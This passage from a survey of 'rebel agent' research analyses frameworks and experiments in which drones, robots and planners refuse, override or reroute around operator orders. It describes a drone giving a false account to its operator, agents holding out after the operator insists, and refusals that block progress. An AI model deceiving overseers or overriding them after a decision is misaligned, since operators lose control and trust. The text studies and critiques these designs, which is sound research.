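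Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that an operator who knows an agent can rebel is more likely to blame its unexpected behaviour on rebellion or a change of goal. The operator might assume a compliant drone had a good reason to turn back at the fire, but would be suspicious if a drone capable of rebellion did the same. An agent that can refuse therefore needs to explain its behaviour more, even on trips when it obeys.

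A good first question for the operator to ask is "Were you pursuing another goal?" The drone that went around the water can truthfully answer no, and the operator can then ask why it chose its route. The drone that abandoned its delivery to fly a crash victim to hospital has to answer yes, and the operator can then ask why it ranked the new goal above the delivery.

To answer an operator's questions, the agent needs a record of its own decisions. An agent that uses goal-driven autonomy could trace a new goal back to the explanation that prompted it, then to the discrepancy the agent noticed and the plan it was following. Its answers can become more detailed as the operator asks more. The agent might first say that it dropped a goal because of a discrepancy it couldn't resolve, then identify the action it couldn't carry out and the part of the goal that depended on that action.

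A complete record could become very large, because an agent might take thousands of actions and change its goal several times before anyone asks a question. Dannenhauer and colleagues ask whether the agent should store the alternative plans it considered or work out an explanation only when someone wants one. Working it out later saves memory and computing time, but the agent might construct a good justification that played no part in its original decision.

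The timing of explanations also matters. If the drone reports the fire when it sees it, the operator can follow the rest of the flight without confusion. With live explanations, though, operators may be tempted to question every small change of course, even those that don't affect the delivery. But if they leave all their questions until the end, they may have dozens or hundreds, and Dannenhauer and colleagues warn that they may decide the robot is untrustworthy and stop using it.

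Their proposals come from worked examples, not from an experiment with operators. Researchers still need to test how much explanation people want and whether it would help them tell a justified departure from a bad one.

### Counternarrative intelligence

An agent that can explain a rebellion may also be able to make it look better than it was. Coman and Aha use the term counternarrative intelligence for the ability to give a different account of events and use it to voice or defend a rebellion, whether honestly or to deceive. The term already appears in the title of their 2017 conference paper, which is on the workshop's list of *Key Publications*.

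The drone that helps the crash victim could use this ability sincerely. The operator sees that the package hasn't arrived and concludes that the drone has failed. The drone explains that it gave up the delivery to save a life. Both accounts fit the undelivered package, but the drone's includes the crash, which the operator couldn't see.

A drone could deceive an operator who isn't there to watch it. Suppose the operator tells it to fly a delivery straight across water, but it goes around because it considers the crossing dangerous. If it then falsely reports that a fire blocked the direct route, the operator will think it had no choice and will see no reason to discuss how it judges the risk of crossing water. The drone will probably make the same kind of detour on the next delivery.

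A drone can give a false account without intending to deceive. It might report a fire that never existed because its heat sensor is faulty, or give the wrong reasons for an action because it reconstructs them afterwards. Operators find these errors hard to distinguish from lies, although the remedies are different. The first error requires a new sensor, and the second requires a better record of the drone's decisions.

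Deceptive narratives are useful in fiction. Smith would be a more convincing character if he could blame a careless clerk when the warden discovered the errors. But if a working drone gave deceptive explanations, they would defeat the purpose of asking for one. The operator would need evidence that doesn't depend on the drone's account, such as camera images of the fire or a fuel reading from the moment it turned for home.

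## The stages of a rebellion and the question of who decides

Aha and Coman divide a rebellion into four stages: pre-rebellion, rebellion deliberation, rebellion execution and post-rebellion. A rebellion can involve several decisions. For example, an operator may believe a drone's reason for refusing an order but still insist that the drone carry it out, and the drone then has to decide again whether to obey.

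### The four stages

Pre-rebellion is the stage leading up to the objection, when the agent watches for changes relevant to its motivation. When Cara turns down a task to spare her colleagues, this stage has lasted for years, because she has observed how they work for as long as she has known them. Her growing reluctance may show in her behaviour before she refuses. She can also plan how to word a refusal so it doesn't spoil a long working relationship.

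During deliberation, the agent assesses its motivating and supporting factors to decide whether to rebel. Cara, for example, considers whether her teammates are under too much strain to take on more. Aha and Coman define deliberation as any episode of such assessment during pre-rebellion or execution, so it isn't a separate period of time, even though it comes second in the list. It can also stop a rebellion that has already begun. If Cara learns halfway through her refusal that two new colleagues start on Monday, she may reconsider and accept the task.

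The execution stage starts when something triggers the rebellion, and the agent then expresses it. In the post-rebellion stage, the agent responds to the Interactor's reaction. It may repeat its objection, perhaps more forcefully, or drop it, and it may also need to repair trust.

Aha and Coman compare their stages with negotiation expert William Ury's advice to prepare a "no", deliver it and follow it through. They also accept that stages can overlap or be missing. For example, a robot that stops because someone has stepped in front of it has hardly any pre-rebellion stage.

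Mirsky uses a different sequence, first proposed for robot guide dogs. The agent starts with standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe. It interprets the handler's immediate wish, infers how the handler means to achieve it, and checks that plan against both the wish and the standing objectives. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. This sequence gives more detail about how an agent arrives at an objection, but it ends with mediation, so it has no separate step for a handler who rejects the alternative.

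### What triggers a rebellion

A designer could use a threshold, like the discontent score of five in Aha and Coman's example. Suppose the delivery robot's score rises by one point whenever an employee gives it an order that makes the building slightly less safe. It will carry out five such orders and refuse the sixth, which may be no worse than the first. The employee who gave the sixth order wouldn't understand the refusal unless the robot mentioned the other five.

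A single sufficient trigger, by contrast, causes a rebellion whatever else is true. For example, the robot might refuse any order to block a fire exit, even on its first day. This is easier for people to predict, but the robot can't weigh the event against anything else. Aha and Coman also mention sets of conditions, such as the five tests that Briggs and Scheutz apply to an order.

The trigger can depend on the present state or on a predicted one. A robot that considers only the present will object once the parcel blocks the exit, while one that predicts can object before putting the parcel down. Predictions may be wrong, so the second robot will sometimes object to harm that would never have happened. Aha and Coman add that an agent could attach modelled hope or fear to possible futures, so two robots might make the same forecast but only the more fearful one would refuse.

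The simulated rescue vehicles of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use prediction without emotion. When the utilitarian vehicle is about to move and has room on board, it looks for waiting victims within five squares. It then calculates what its score would be after picking one up:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Having one more victim on board adds 50 points. If the trip takes six units of time and avoids all hazards, the predicted score is 44 points higher, so the vehicle makes the detour. On trips this short, the 50 points will usually outweigh the points lost unless someone's deadline passes on the way. In practice, the formula comes close to having a single trigger, the presence of a nearby victim, even though it looks like careful weighing.

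Slavkovik and colleagues point out that examining every order closely would slow a machine down, and they suggest three ways to decide which orders to examine. Designers can list in advance the tasks, situations or users that call for a refusal. They can also set thresholds that prompt a check, such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task. Or the machine can check orders at random at first and learn which kinds tend to cause trouble, though it would presumably carry out some bad orders unchecked while it learned.

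### A drone objects to its orders

Boggs and colleagues implemented most of the four stages in the herbicide drone, which objects when its spray would also hit endangered plants. The Plant Protection Domain, the drone's world, is a square grid in which each plant fills one square. Neither drones nor operators may enter a plant's square, because feet or wind from the rotors might damage an endangered plant or spread the seeds of an invasive one. Drones move one square at a time. The operator on the ground has information about where the invasive plants are and wants all of them removed.

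Both the drones and the operator run on the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA), which repeats six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. A drone rebels in the interpret and evaluate phases, before it has planned how to carry out the order.

Suppose the operator orders a drone to remove an invasive shrub, and two endangered orchids grow within range of the spray.

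1. The drone finds the goal possible but undesirable because of the orchids, so it marks the goal as one to rebel against.
2. It tells the operator that it objects, gives the orchids as its reason, and suggests an alternative, such as a different shrub with no orchids nearby.
3. The operator accepts or rejects the objection. If it accepts, it chooses one of the alternatives and remembers not to give this drone the original goal again. That ends the episode.
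4. If the operator insists, the drone decides whether to give in. If it does, it sprays the shrub and remembers not to object to this goal in future. Otherwise it abandons the goal and will automatically rebel against it from then on.

One endangered plant within range is enough to make the drone object, even if the spray would also remove five invasive plants. The drone doesn't weigh good effects against bad ones when it decides to object, although Boggs and colleagues present their approach as a way of doing so, in contrast to robots that refuse any harmful act.

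Boggs and colleagues write that their drones go through every stage except pre-rebellion, because the drones only react to orders. But a drone also inspects the area around its target, and can warn another drone about a plant the other can't see. Under Aha and Coman's broad definition, both behaviors look like pre-rebellion, if only a short one. Boggs and colleagues also say that no post-rebellion occurs when the operator accepts the objection. For Aha and Coman, however, that stage includes maintaining trust, which may need attention even then. For example, an operator who has accepted ten objections in one morning might start to doubt the drone.

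The memory in the last step suits a world where plants never move, but it would be riskier elsewhere. A drone that agreed once to spray a field and never objected again might spray it while people were picnicking there.

### The final say

Boggs and colleagues give the drone the final say because it is "the actor in the field". This is a good reason for the drone to speak up, since the operator may not know about the orchids, but a weaker reason for letting it overrule the reply. An operator who still insists after receiving a message about the orchids may think that removing the shrub matters more, and the drone's view of the ground doesn't make it a better judge of that. Being in the field would still be useful if something changed after the message, for example if a hiker walked into range.

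Slavkovik and colleagues treat a human override as the start of another round of deliberation, in which the machine reconsiders the order knowing that the person insists on it. Without a limit on the number of rounds, or someone with the power to stop them, this could go on indefinitely. Boggs and colleagues avoid this by allowing one objection, one reply and one final decision. The rescue vehicles of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues have no such exchange with the user, so a vehicle's own decision to change course is final.

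Mirsky links the question to how much autonomy the agent has. At one level, software only suggests corrections. At the next, an agent can ignore an unsafe command, as a guide dog does when it refuses to cross a road. At the level above that, it can temporarily take control from the person. The herbicide drone is closest to the guide dog, because it can refuse to spray but can't stop the operator from applying the herbicide by hand.

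### The experiment

Boggs and colleagues wanted to find out how the outcome depends on the firmness of both sides. They placed five drones and one operator in a grid of ten squares by ten and varied four things:

- plant density, with plants on 10%, 20% or 40% of the squares;
- the ratio of endangered to invasive plants, which was 0.5, 1 or 1.5;
- the operator's resolve, meaning the probability that it rejects an objection, at 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%;
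- the drones' "rebelliousness", at the same five levels.

This makes 225 combinations, each run three times, for a total of 675 runs. In each run, the researchers recorded the percentage of invasive plants killed and the percentage of endangered plants still alive at the end.

The last setting, "rebelliousness", is misleadingly named. It is the probability that a drone gives in after the operator rejects its objection. A drone with a rebelliousness of 0.25 gives in a quarter of the time, so a higher number means a less rebellious drone. "Readiness to give in" would be a better name. The paper's conclusion adds to the confusion by using "rebelliousness" in its ordinary sense, crediting "heightened" rebelliousness with saving endangered plants.

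No people took part, since the operator was also a program. Both sides made their decisions by weighted random choice, so the drone's explanation could not persuade the operator. An operator with a resolve of 75% rejected three in four objections on average, whether the spray threatened one orchid or six.

If r is the operator's resolve and g is the drone's readiness to give in, the probability that the drone sprays after objecting is r × g, because the operator has to insist and the drone has to give in.

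| | Drone never gives in | Gives in half the time | Always gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator never insists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Operator insists half the time | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Operator always insists | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The bottom right corner amounts to complete obedience, since the drone's objection never changes anything. If either side never pushes for the spraying, the drone does not spray the disputed plants.

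As the operator's resolve rose from 0 to 100%, the share of invasive plants removed went up by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about the same amount. As the drones' readiness to give in rose from 0 to 100%, the two shares moved in the same directions, but by only about 20 points each.

Boggs and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a drone's persistence matters only if the operator rejects its objection. But the operator's resolve likewise matters only if the drone might give in, and swapping the two sides in the table changes nothing. The experiment used the same five levels for both, so if outcomes depended only on r × g, both settings should have had about the same effect. Something else must have made the operator's resolve more important, possibly how the program handled goals after a refusal, which Boggs and colleagues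 describe only briefly.

For instance, when the operator accepts an objection, it remembers not to give the goal to that particular drone, but it can still give the same goal to another one. Suppose each of the five drones has a 25% chance of spraying, and the operator can ask them all in turn. If their decisions are independent, the chance that one of them eventually sprays is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The orchids would therefore probably die even though each drone has the final say over its own sprayer.

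Plant density also affects how often a disagreement can arise. Suppose the plants are scattered at random, with equal numbers of both kinds, and a drone away from the edge sprays all eight squares around it. The chance that it hits at least one endangered plant along with its target is about 30% at the lowest density and 80% at the highest. Boggs and colleagues suggest that a drone might adjust how readily it rebels based on the density around it, but they had not tested this.

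### What the scores reward

Boggs and colleagues scored each mission as a whole by combining the two percentages, with three possible weightings. The even weighting counts both equally, the "careless" one counts the removal of invasive plants twice as much as the survival of endangered ones, and the "cautious" one does the opposite.

The effect is easy to see if the score is a weighted average. Suppose drones that never give in remove 40% of the invasive plants and save 80% of the endangered ones, while drones that always give in remove 60% and save 60%. The starting figures are invented, but the 20-point shifts match the experiment.

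| Weighting | Never gives in | Always gives in | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | (2 × 40 + 80) / 3 = 53.3 | (2 × 60 + 60) / 3 = 60 | +6.7 |
| Even | (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 | 0 |
| Cautious | (40 + 2 × 80) / 3 = 66.7 | (60 + 2 × 60) / 3 = 60 | −6.7 |

Persistent drones did better under the cautious weighting and worse under the careless one. Boggs and colleagues conclude that under the even weighting, the drones' rebelliousness "does not matter".

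In the example, a fifth of the endangered plants die in exchange for the removal of a fifth of the invasive ones, and the score stays at 60. Someone who thinks the operator can always pull up an invasive shrub later but can't bring back an endangered orchid would not consider this an even trade.

Weighting the percentages evenly also doesn't treat individual plants equally. When plants cover 40% of the grid and there are 1.5 endangered plants for every invasive one, the grid has 24 endangered plants and 16 invasive ones. Killing one invasive plant then raises the invasive-plant percentage by 6.25 points, while losing one endangered plant lowers the endangered-plant percentage by about 4.2. The score therefore gives each invasive plant the same weight as 1.5 endangered ones.

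### Whether there is an ideal amount of rebellion

Boggs and colleagues expected to find a rate of rebellion that does the most good, but the results they describe in *The Ideal Rebellion* don't show a best rate between the extremes. Never giving in is best under the cautious weighting, always giving in is best under the careless one, and any rate will do under the even one. The abstract nevertheless reports that drones operating within the ideal rate score higher.

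Rolling dice makes this likely. If carrying out a disputed order would change the score by v, the expected change is r × g × v. The drone therefore does best by always giving in when v is positive and never giving in when v is negative. Any probability in between produces an average of those two results, which can't be higher than the better one.

Boggs and colleagues also conclude that a rebel agent would need to estimate its operator's resolve to choose the right level of rebelliousness. The same formula suggests it wouldn't, because a more resolute operator makes the drone's decision matter more but doesn't change whether v is positive or negative. The drone would need the estimate if holding out had a downside of its own, such as losing the operator's trust, but the score didn't include one.

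An intermediate rate could still be best if the effects of different orders overlapped. For example, two drones might have orders that would kill the same invasive shrub but different orchids. One should then refuse and the other obey, and if neither can find out what the other is doing, it may be better for each to toss a coin than for both to do the same thing. However, the reported results show no sign of a peak at an intermediate rate.

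A drone that chose which orders to refuse could do better than one that refused at random. Suppose there are equal numbers of invasive and endangered plants, and the operator always insists. One order would kill three invasive plants and one endangered plant, a net gain of two. Another would kill one invasive plant and two endangered ones, a net loss of one.

- A drone that always gives in gains one point.
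- A drone that never gives in gains nothing.
- A drone that tosses a coin each time gains half a point on average.
- A drone that refuses only the second order gains two points.

The last two drones each refuse half their orders on average, so the rate of rebellion doesn't explain why one does four times as well as the other.

The rescue vehicles support this point, since they depart from their orders by rule and not by chance. The dutiful vehicle makes an extra rescue only if it can still save its assigned victim, and it makes at most one per mission. The utilitarian-deontic vehicle has neither restriction. Yet when hazards caused no delay, the dutiful vehicle rescued more people, an average of 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic vehicle.

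### Drones that always speak up

The experiment varied how long drones persisted, but not whether they objected. Mohammad and colleagues, who later replaced chance with violated goal expectations, describe the original drone as also deciding at random whether to object. But according to Boggs and colleagues, the drone always tells the operator about a conflict, and the only thing that varies is whether it ignores the answer. Even the least persistent drone in the experiment therefore objected, and a lenient operator would then accept the objection.

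Boggs and colleagues propose testing a two-stage rebellion, in which a drone may keep its objection to itself. If o is the probability that it objects, the chance that it sprays becomes:

(1 − o) + o × r × g

Suppose that when the drone objects, the operator insists half the time, and the drone then gives in half the time. A drone that always objects will spray in 25% of disputed cases. If it objects only half the time, that figure rises to 62.5%. In most of the additional cases, if the drone had mentioned the orchids, either the operator would have cancelled the order or the drone would have held out.

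A drone might still be right to keep quiet at times, because an operator who gets a message about every dandelion may stop reading them. But the drone would need some way to tell trivial objections from serious ones, and a random draw can't do that.

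## Stopping the task or finding another way to do it

When its operator insists on an order, the herbicide drone can only spray or not spray. Other orders allow more responses. A drone that won't fly through a storm can stop and wait for new instructions, or it can fly around the storm and still arrive. In *R-HTN*, released in February 2026, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built agents that respond in each of these ways and compared them with agents that simply obey. The same researchers' newer rescue vehicles, from September, don't stop and wait.

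### Tasks, methods and directives

The planners described so far search for actions that lead to a goal. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner instead starts with a task and breaks it into smaller tasks. A task can be an activity with no particular end state, such as searching for nearby mines, an example from *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (Yuan, Munoz-Avila and colleagues, 2022).

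A primitive task corresponds to a single action, such as moving up one cell. For a compound task, the planner needs a method, which replaces the task with smaller ones when certain conditions hold. The planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain. Designers often write these methods by hand, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes the time this takes as a drawback of HTN planning.

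Suppose a user orders a drone to reach a brown square on a grid. If the square is at least two cells away, one method replaces "reach brown" with "move up" followed by "reach brown" again. If the square is next to the drone, another method replaces the task with a single move. The drone plans one move, makes it and observes the result before planning the next. This is called online planning, and it is useful when the surroundings change during the flight.

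Muñoz-Avila and colleagues add directives to this planner. A directive is a built-in rule that the agent must respect while it carries out its user's orders. Each directive is written as a function δ that returns True if a state breaks the rule and False otherwise. For example, if the drone is in cell (10,11) and storm 7 covers that cell, the directive about storm 7 returns True.

A state contains a discrepancy if it breaks a directive. The researchers define three types of discrepancy. In the table, s is the present state, πₙ is the next n actions of the plan, and πₙ(s) is the state those actions lead to.

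| Type | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | δ(s) = True | The drone is in a hazard zone |
| Projected | δ(πₙ(s)) = True | The drone's plan will take it into a hazard zone |
| Adaptive | δ(π′ₙ(s)) = False, and π′ achieves the goal g | A repaired plan π′ avoids the zone and still reaches the destination |

The name "adaptive discrepancy" is misleading, because nothing is wrong in that case. The agent has found a plan that removes a projected discrepancy.

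The formula for projected discrepancies can also miss discrepancies along the way when n is greater than one, because it tests only the final state. A drone beside a storm two cells wide would be on the other side after three steps, so it would pass the test for n = 3 despite flying through the storm. It would have to test every step to detect the storm reliably. The agents in the experiments avoid this problem because they look only one step ahead.

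### Replacing "down" with "left"

Before each move, the R-HTN program does the following:

1. It takes the first task on its list. If the task is compound, it applies a method and starts again with the new list.
2. If the task is primitive, it tests whether the present state breaks any directive. If so, it calls a repair procedure, which returns a changed task list.
3. If the present state is clear, it predicts the state after the move and tests that too. If the predicted state breaks a directive, it calls another repair procedure.
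4. If a repair has changed the list, it returns to step 1 without moving. Otherwise it makes the move, observes the new state and continues with the remaining tasks.

Designers have to write the repair procedures for each new setting. In the drone example, the list is "down", then "reach pink", but moving down would take the drone into a hazard zone. Up, left and right are clear. The repair procedure chooses the move that ends closest to the pink square, counting grid steps without diagonals. That move is left, so the list becomes "left", then "reach pink". The drone moves left and plans again from there. If the zone has disappeared by then, the direct route is open again.

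This rule can fail when the destination is straight below the drone, on the far side of the zone. Moving up, left or right would each put the drone one step further from the destination, so the three moves tie. If the program breaks the tie by choosing up, its method may send the drone straight back down to the same zone. If the zone never moves, the drone could go up and down until it ran out of energy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave gaps between the zones, which guarantees that a route exists but not that this rule will find it.

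Rewriting the task list predates R-HTN. Yuan and colleagues built a patrol boat that adds a search of the surrounding cells to its list when it finds a mine. They presented this as a way to handle unexpected events and did not mention rebellion. Their boat revises its list only after it has acted, whereas an R-HTN agent also checks its next move before making it.

### Three kinds of agent on a grid

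Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared a compliant agent, which ignores directives, with two kinds of rebel agent. When a directive blocks its task, the nonadaptive rebel gives up the task and waits for a new command, while the adaptive rebel repairs its task list and continues.

They were thinking of operators who control several drones at once. In earlier experiments they cite, such operators often failed to reroute drones when airspace was restricted without warning. Their own test used a 20-by-20 grid with ten 2-by-2 hazard zones. Five drones started from the same cell, and a simulated user sent each to a different destination.

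Each drone had 38 points, just enough for a shortest route between opposite corners. An ordinary move used one point, and a move into, out of or within a hazard zone used 20. The researchers tried eleven settings, from zones that never moved to zones with a 50% chance of moving at each step, and ran 100 episodes per setting for each kind of agent.

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of five | Violations per episode | Points spent per episode |
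|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | About 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half as many as the compliant drones |
| Compliant | About 2 to 3 | About 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Nonadaptive | About 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest |

Adaptive drones miss some destinations because they won't enter one that a zone covers. The ten zones cover 40 of the 400 cells. If the program spreads them evenly, fixed zones will cover about one destination in ten, which would limit five adaptive drones to about 4.5 goals even if they navigated perfectly. Some drones also run out of points on their detours.

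The compliant drones' poor result depends heavily on how many points they lose by entering a zone. Going in and coming out takes 40 points, two more than a drone has at the start, so a compliant drone that flies into a stationary zone is unlikely to get far beyond it. Compliant drones did better when zones moved often, since a zone might leave their path in time. Without the extra loss, 38 points would be enough for any shortest route, so the compliant drones would reach all five destinations and beat the adaptive ones. The rescue vehicles of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues showed a similar reversal once hazards no longer slowed them.

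Nonadaptive drones stopped early, so they spent the fewest points but also reached the fewest destinations. A real operator could reroute a stopped drone, so the experiment probably understates how useful stopping can be. But an operator too busy to notice a hazard may also not have time to answer a waiting drone.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* models stopping when someone is there to respond. The person proposes moves, and the assistant can only obey or disobey. Disobeying leaves everything as it was, so the person has to propose something else. The person can recognise a move that reaches the goal, but only the assistant can tell which moves are harmful, and it blocks those. If a safe path exists and both play optimally, they reach the goal.

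The person and the assistant may instead be in what *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* calls a safety trap, a set of states in which no move reaches the goal and every harmless move leads to another state in the set. The assistant can then prevent harm forever without the person ever reaching the goal. Its score doesn't reflect this failure, because it gains a point for each harmful move it blocks and nothing for reaching the goal. A count of violations has the same weakness, because a drone that never took off would have none.

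Neither kind of R-HTN rebel waits for the hazard to pass, although Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare their agents to a guide dog that waits until it is safe to cross. The zones have a 50% chance of moving at each step, so a blocked drone would often find its path clear after a step or two. Only moves reduce the score, so waiting would not have lowered it.

### The cowardly character

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the zones with monsters and the destinations with piles of gold. A simulated player sends one character to two piles in turn. If the character meets a monster, they fight until one dies. Both start with ten health points and are equally likely to lose a point in each round.

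The adaptive character, which the researchers call a coward, walked around monsters and gave up on gold with a monster standing on it. It never died and collected the most gold. The compliant character died in more than half the games. The nonadaptive character gave up whenever a monster blocked its way, so it also survived, but it collected only about as much gold as the compliant one.

The coward changes its route in the same way as the drone. Its directive specifies a condition to avoid but not a reason to avoid it. "Safety" and "cowardice" are therefore the designers' descriptions, and anyone classifying these rebellions by motive would have to ask the designers.

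### Why there were no violations

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues predicted that the adaptive and nonadaptive agents would never break a directive, and the results confirmed it. A violation would have meant a mistake in the program, because each agent starts outside the zones and tests every move before making it, moves always have the predicted effect, and zones never appear on top of an agent.

No immediate discrepancy arose in the experiments, so they don't show how an agent would cope with one. Outside a simulator, one could arise if a storm formed around a drone. The researchers define the nonadaptive agent as one that stops when it finds itself in violation, although in the tests it stopped before any violation occurred. If a drone in a storm followed that definition literally, it would stay in the storm and wait for orders.

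Wind could also blow a drone sideways into a zone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues expect R-HTN to handle this by rejecting any move that might end in a violation. They say that allowing it to accept a small risk, such as a 5% chance of a violation, would take more work. They also recognise that looking one step ahead is not enough if zones can overlap and drones can't turn back, because a safe move might then lead into a dead end.

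Even a perfect record of avoiding no-fly zones covers only the zones in the agent's data. The drone manufacturer DJI introduced a comparable system of built-in no-fly zones in 2013, but its airport boundaries did not always match those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots who already had official approval to fly also had to apply to DJI and wait for it to unlock the drone, and DJI called such delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. A drone under this system could have respected every boundary and still have needlessly delayed a rescue. In January 2025, DJI replaced the US no-fly zones with warnings, and pilots are now responsible for staying out, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

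### Whether a detour is a rebellion

The user in the drone experiment wants the drones to avoid hazard zones. An adaptive drone that flies around one is doing what the user would probably have told it to do if they had been watching. Like the delivery drone that quietly went around the water, it departs only from the user's expectation that it will take a shortest route.

The detour is not a rebellion as Aha and Coman (2017) define it, because the user gave no order about the route. The nonadaptive drone is the clearer case of rebellion, since it rejects its assignment by giving up a destination it could have reached another way. An adaptive drone rejects its assignment only when a zone covers the destination itself.

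Muñoz-Avila and colleagues have a related doubt about their own agents. They point out that a designer could "compile away" the directive about zones by turning it into an ordinary safety constraint. For example, the designer could specify that "move down" is possible only if the cell below is clear. A standard planner would then find the same kind of detour using the remaining moves. Planners routinely satisfy constraints like this, and going around an obstacle would not normally be called rebellion.

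In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had already designed a planner whose safety constraints override human orders. In one example, a user tells a software robot to free disk space, and a constraint protects files that have no backup on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the planner checks whether it would break the constraint. If it would, the planner can back up the file first or look for another way to free space. If there is no safe way, the robot should refuse the request. This closely resembles the adaptive drone's behaviour, yet Weld and Etzioni concluded that safe planning "can be formulated as a standard planning problem".

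Keeping the directive separate from the actions still has an advantage, even if the agent behaves the same either way. Suppose a storm covers the drone's destination. If the rule is part of the definition of each move, the planner finds no plan and can report only that the destination is unreachable. If the rule is a separate directive, the program could identify it as the obstacle to an otherwise possible route, and the user could decide whether to lift it. The R-HTN agents can't do this yet, since the researchers leave explanations and user overrides to future work.

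### The drone that has to enter a zone

By contrast, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a drone that concludes it must fly through a hazard zone to avoid a crash. They would count this as rebellion because the drone has to work out that it should break the rule in this situation, not just satisfy a fixed constraint.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Slavkovik and colleagues, distinguishes constraints, which an agent cannot violate, from norms, which it can violate and which should allow for exceptions. The R-HTN directives work as constraints. The drone could enter the zone deliberately only if it treated the rule as a norm. Entering would then count as a justified exception, in which an agent breaks a rule whether or not anyone is watching, can defend its decision and expects no penalty.

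Human drone pilots in the United States already have such an exception. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* allows a pilot to deviate from any rule in that part of the code as far as an emergency requires. The pilot must then send a written report if the regulator asks for one. An R-HTN drone whose only directive was to avoid hazard zones could not use this exception, so it would crash rather than enter a hazard zone.

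But it is doubtful whether the drone that enters the zone is rebelling against its user, who presumably doesn't want it to crash either. The researchers' contrast depends on how much the agent deliberates, whereas the 2017 definition depends on whether it objects to or rejects something. Deliberation may make a rebellion more intelligent, but it doesn't reliably show whether an agent has rebelled. The nonadaptive drone rejects its task after one simple test, while another drone might reason at length about how best to do as it was told.

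### When directives conflict

If the researchers also gave the drone a directive against crashing, it could face a situation where every available move breaks a directive, such as when it can only avoid an approaching aircraft by entering a storm. R-HTN goes through its directives one by one and repairs the first violation it finds, a choice that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Whether the drone gives priority to avoiding the aircraft or the storm could depend on which directive the programmer listed first.

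The drone might not move at all. The program checks the new list after each repair before acting, so if avoiding the aircraft sends the drone into the storm, and avoiding the storm sends it back into the aircraft's path, the program could switch between the two moves indefinitely. This never happened in the experiments because the directives concerned only zones or monsters, and the drone always had a clear cell to move to.

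Weld and Etzioni avoided such conflicts by making their constraints forbid only new harm. A robot that does nothing then satisfies all of them, so refusing is always safe. But they also assumed that only the robot's actions change the world. The approaching aircraft breaks that assumption, and the drone will crash if it does nothing.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) offers a less arbitrary solution. Each norm has a weight, and the agent may suspend a norm but incurs a penalty proportional to the norm's weight at every step of the suspension. Suppose the rule about storms has a weight of 1 and the rule about crashes a weight of 100. Ignoring any discount for later penalties, three steps through the storm add up to 3 points, far less than the penalty for a crash, so the drone flies through it. Each further step adds another point, so the drone also has a reason to get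 out quickly.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) instead assumes that the agent must permanently drop one of the conflicting norms, and lets designers choose the policy for deciding which one. This would work badly for a drone, because if it dropped its norm against flying in storms during one emergency, it would be free to fly through every later storm.

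To set the weights, someone still has to decide in advance how bad a minute in a storm is compared with a collision. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* warns that deployed systems will inevitably face situations where no course of action fully satisfies every rule and goal. Some of those conflicts will involve rules that nobody thought to weigh against each other.

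## Combining the categories and testing them on hard cases

Aha and Coman call two combinations of their categories noncompliance and nonconformity, but neither name indicates how openly the agent protests. Crossing all three dimensions gives eight combinations. Some fit several working systems, while others are hard to illustrate even with an invented example.

### The eight combinations

In the table, "implicit" covers any protest that others have to infer, and "reactive" means rejecting a request made of the agent.

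| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Inward, reactive (noncompliance) | The Nao robot refuses to walk off a ledge; the herbicide drone tells its operator why it objects to spraying | The nonadaptive drone gives up a blocked destination and waits; a rescue vehicle sent to save John goes to Sheila |
| Inward, proactive (nonconformity) | Doubtful: Cara the engineer stops work over a dangerous flaw | Cara gives her own answer in the line experiment |
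| Outward, reactive | Doubtful: a robot on a ship corrects Laura when she suggests going to the wrong fire | Empty |
| Outward, proactive | The patrol robot corrects its teammate; Cara leads a protest campaign | Doubtful: a companion robot taps a busy parent to draw attention to a child |

Cara the engineer belongs in the top row if her original assignment counts as a request. A clearer example of open nonconformity would be a delivery robot that sees the other robots taking a shortcut through the kitchen and announces that it will keep to the corridor. Nobody has asked it to use the kitchen, so it is resisting only the other robots' habit.

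The robot on the ship is a doubtful case because Laura's plan also concerned the robot's own behaviour. The tap on the parent's shoulder may not be an objection, since a parent could take it as criticism or as news that the child is bored.

An agent would fill the empty cell if it answered a person's request by only hinting that it disapproved of that person's behaviour. For example, an employee might ask the delivery robot to approve a stack of boxes against the fire exit, and the robot might reply with the legal width of a fire exit. People sometimes hint like this to be polite. But a robot's hint could easily go unnoticed, so a designer would have little reason to prefer it to a plain objection.

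The nonconformity row contains no working systems, only Cara. Planning agents receive their goals as explicit requests, which gives them something definite to reject. An agent has to work out what others expect before it can resist an unspoken expectation. The delivery drone that flew around the water couldn't do this because it had no information that its operator wanted a direct flight.

### The warden and the prisoner

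Amos-Binks and colleagues tested the 2017 framework on a story called Prison, in which a program controls a prisoner named Smith and a human player controls the warden. In the planned story, Smith befriends the warden and they agree to work together to clear Smith's name. Smith embezzles money, then requests a trial. The warden approves the trial, and Smith testifies and is exonerated.

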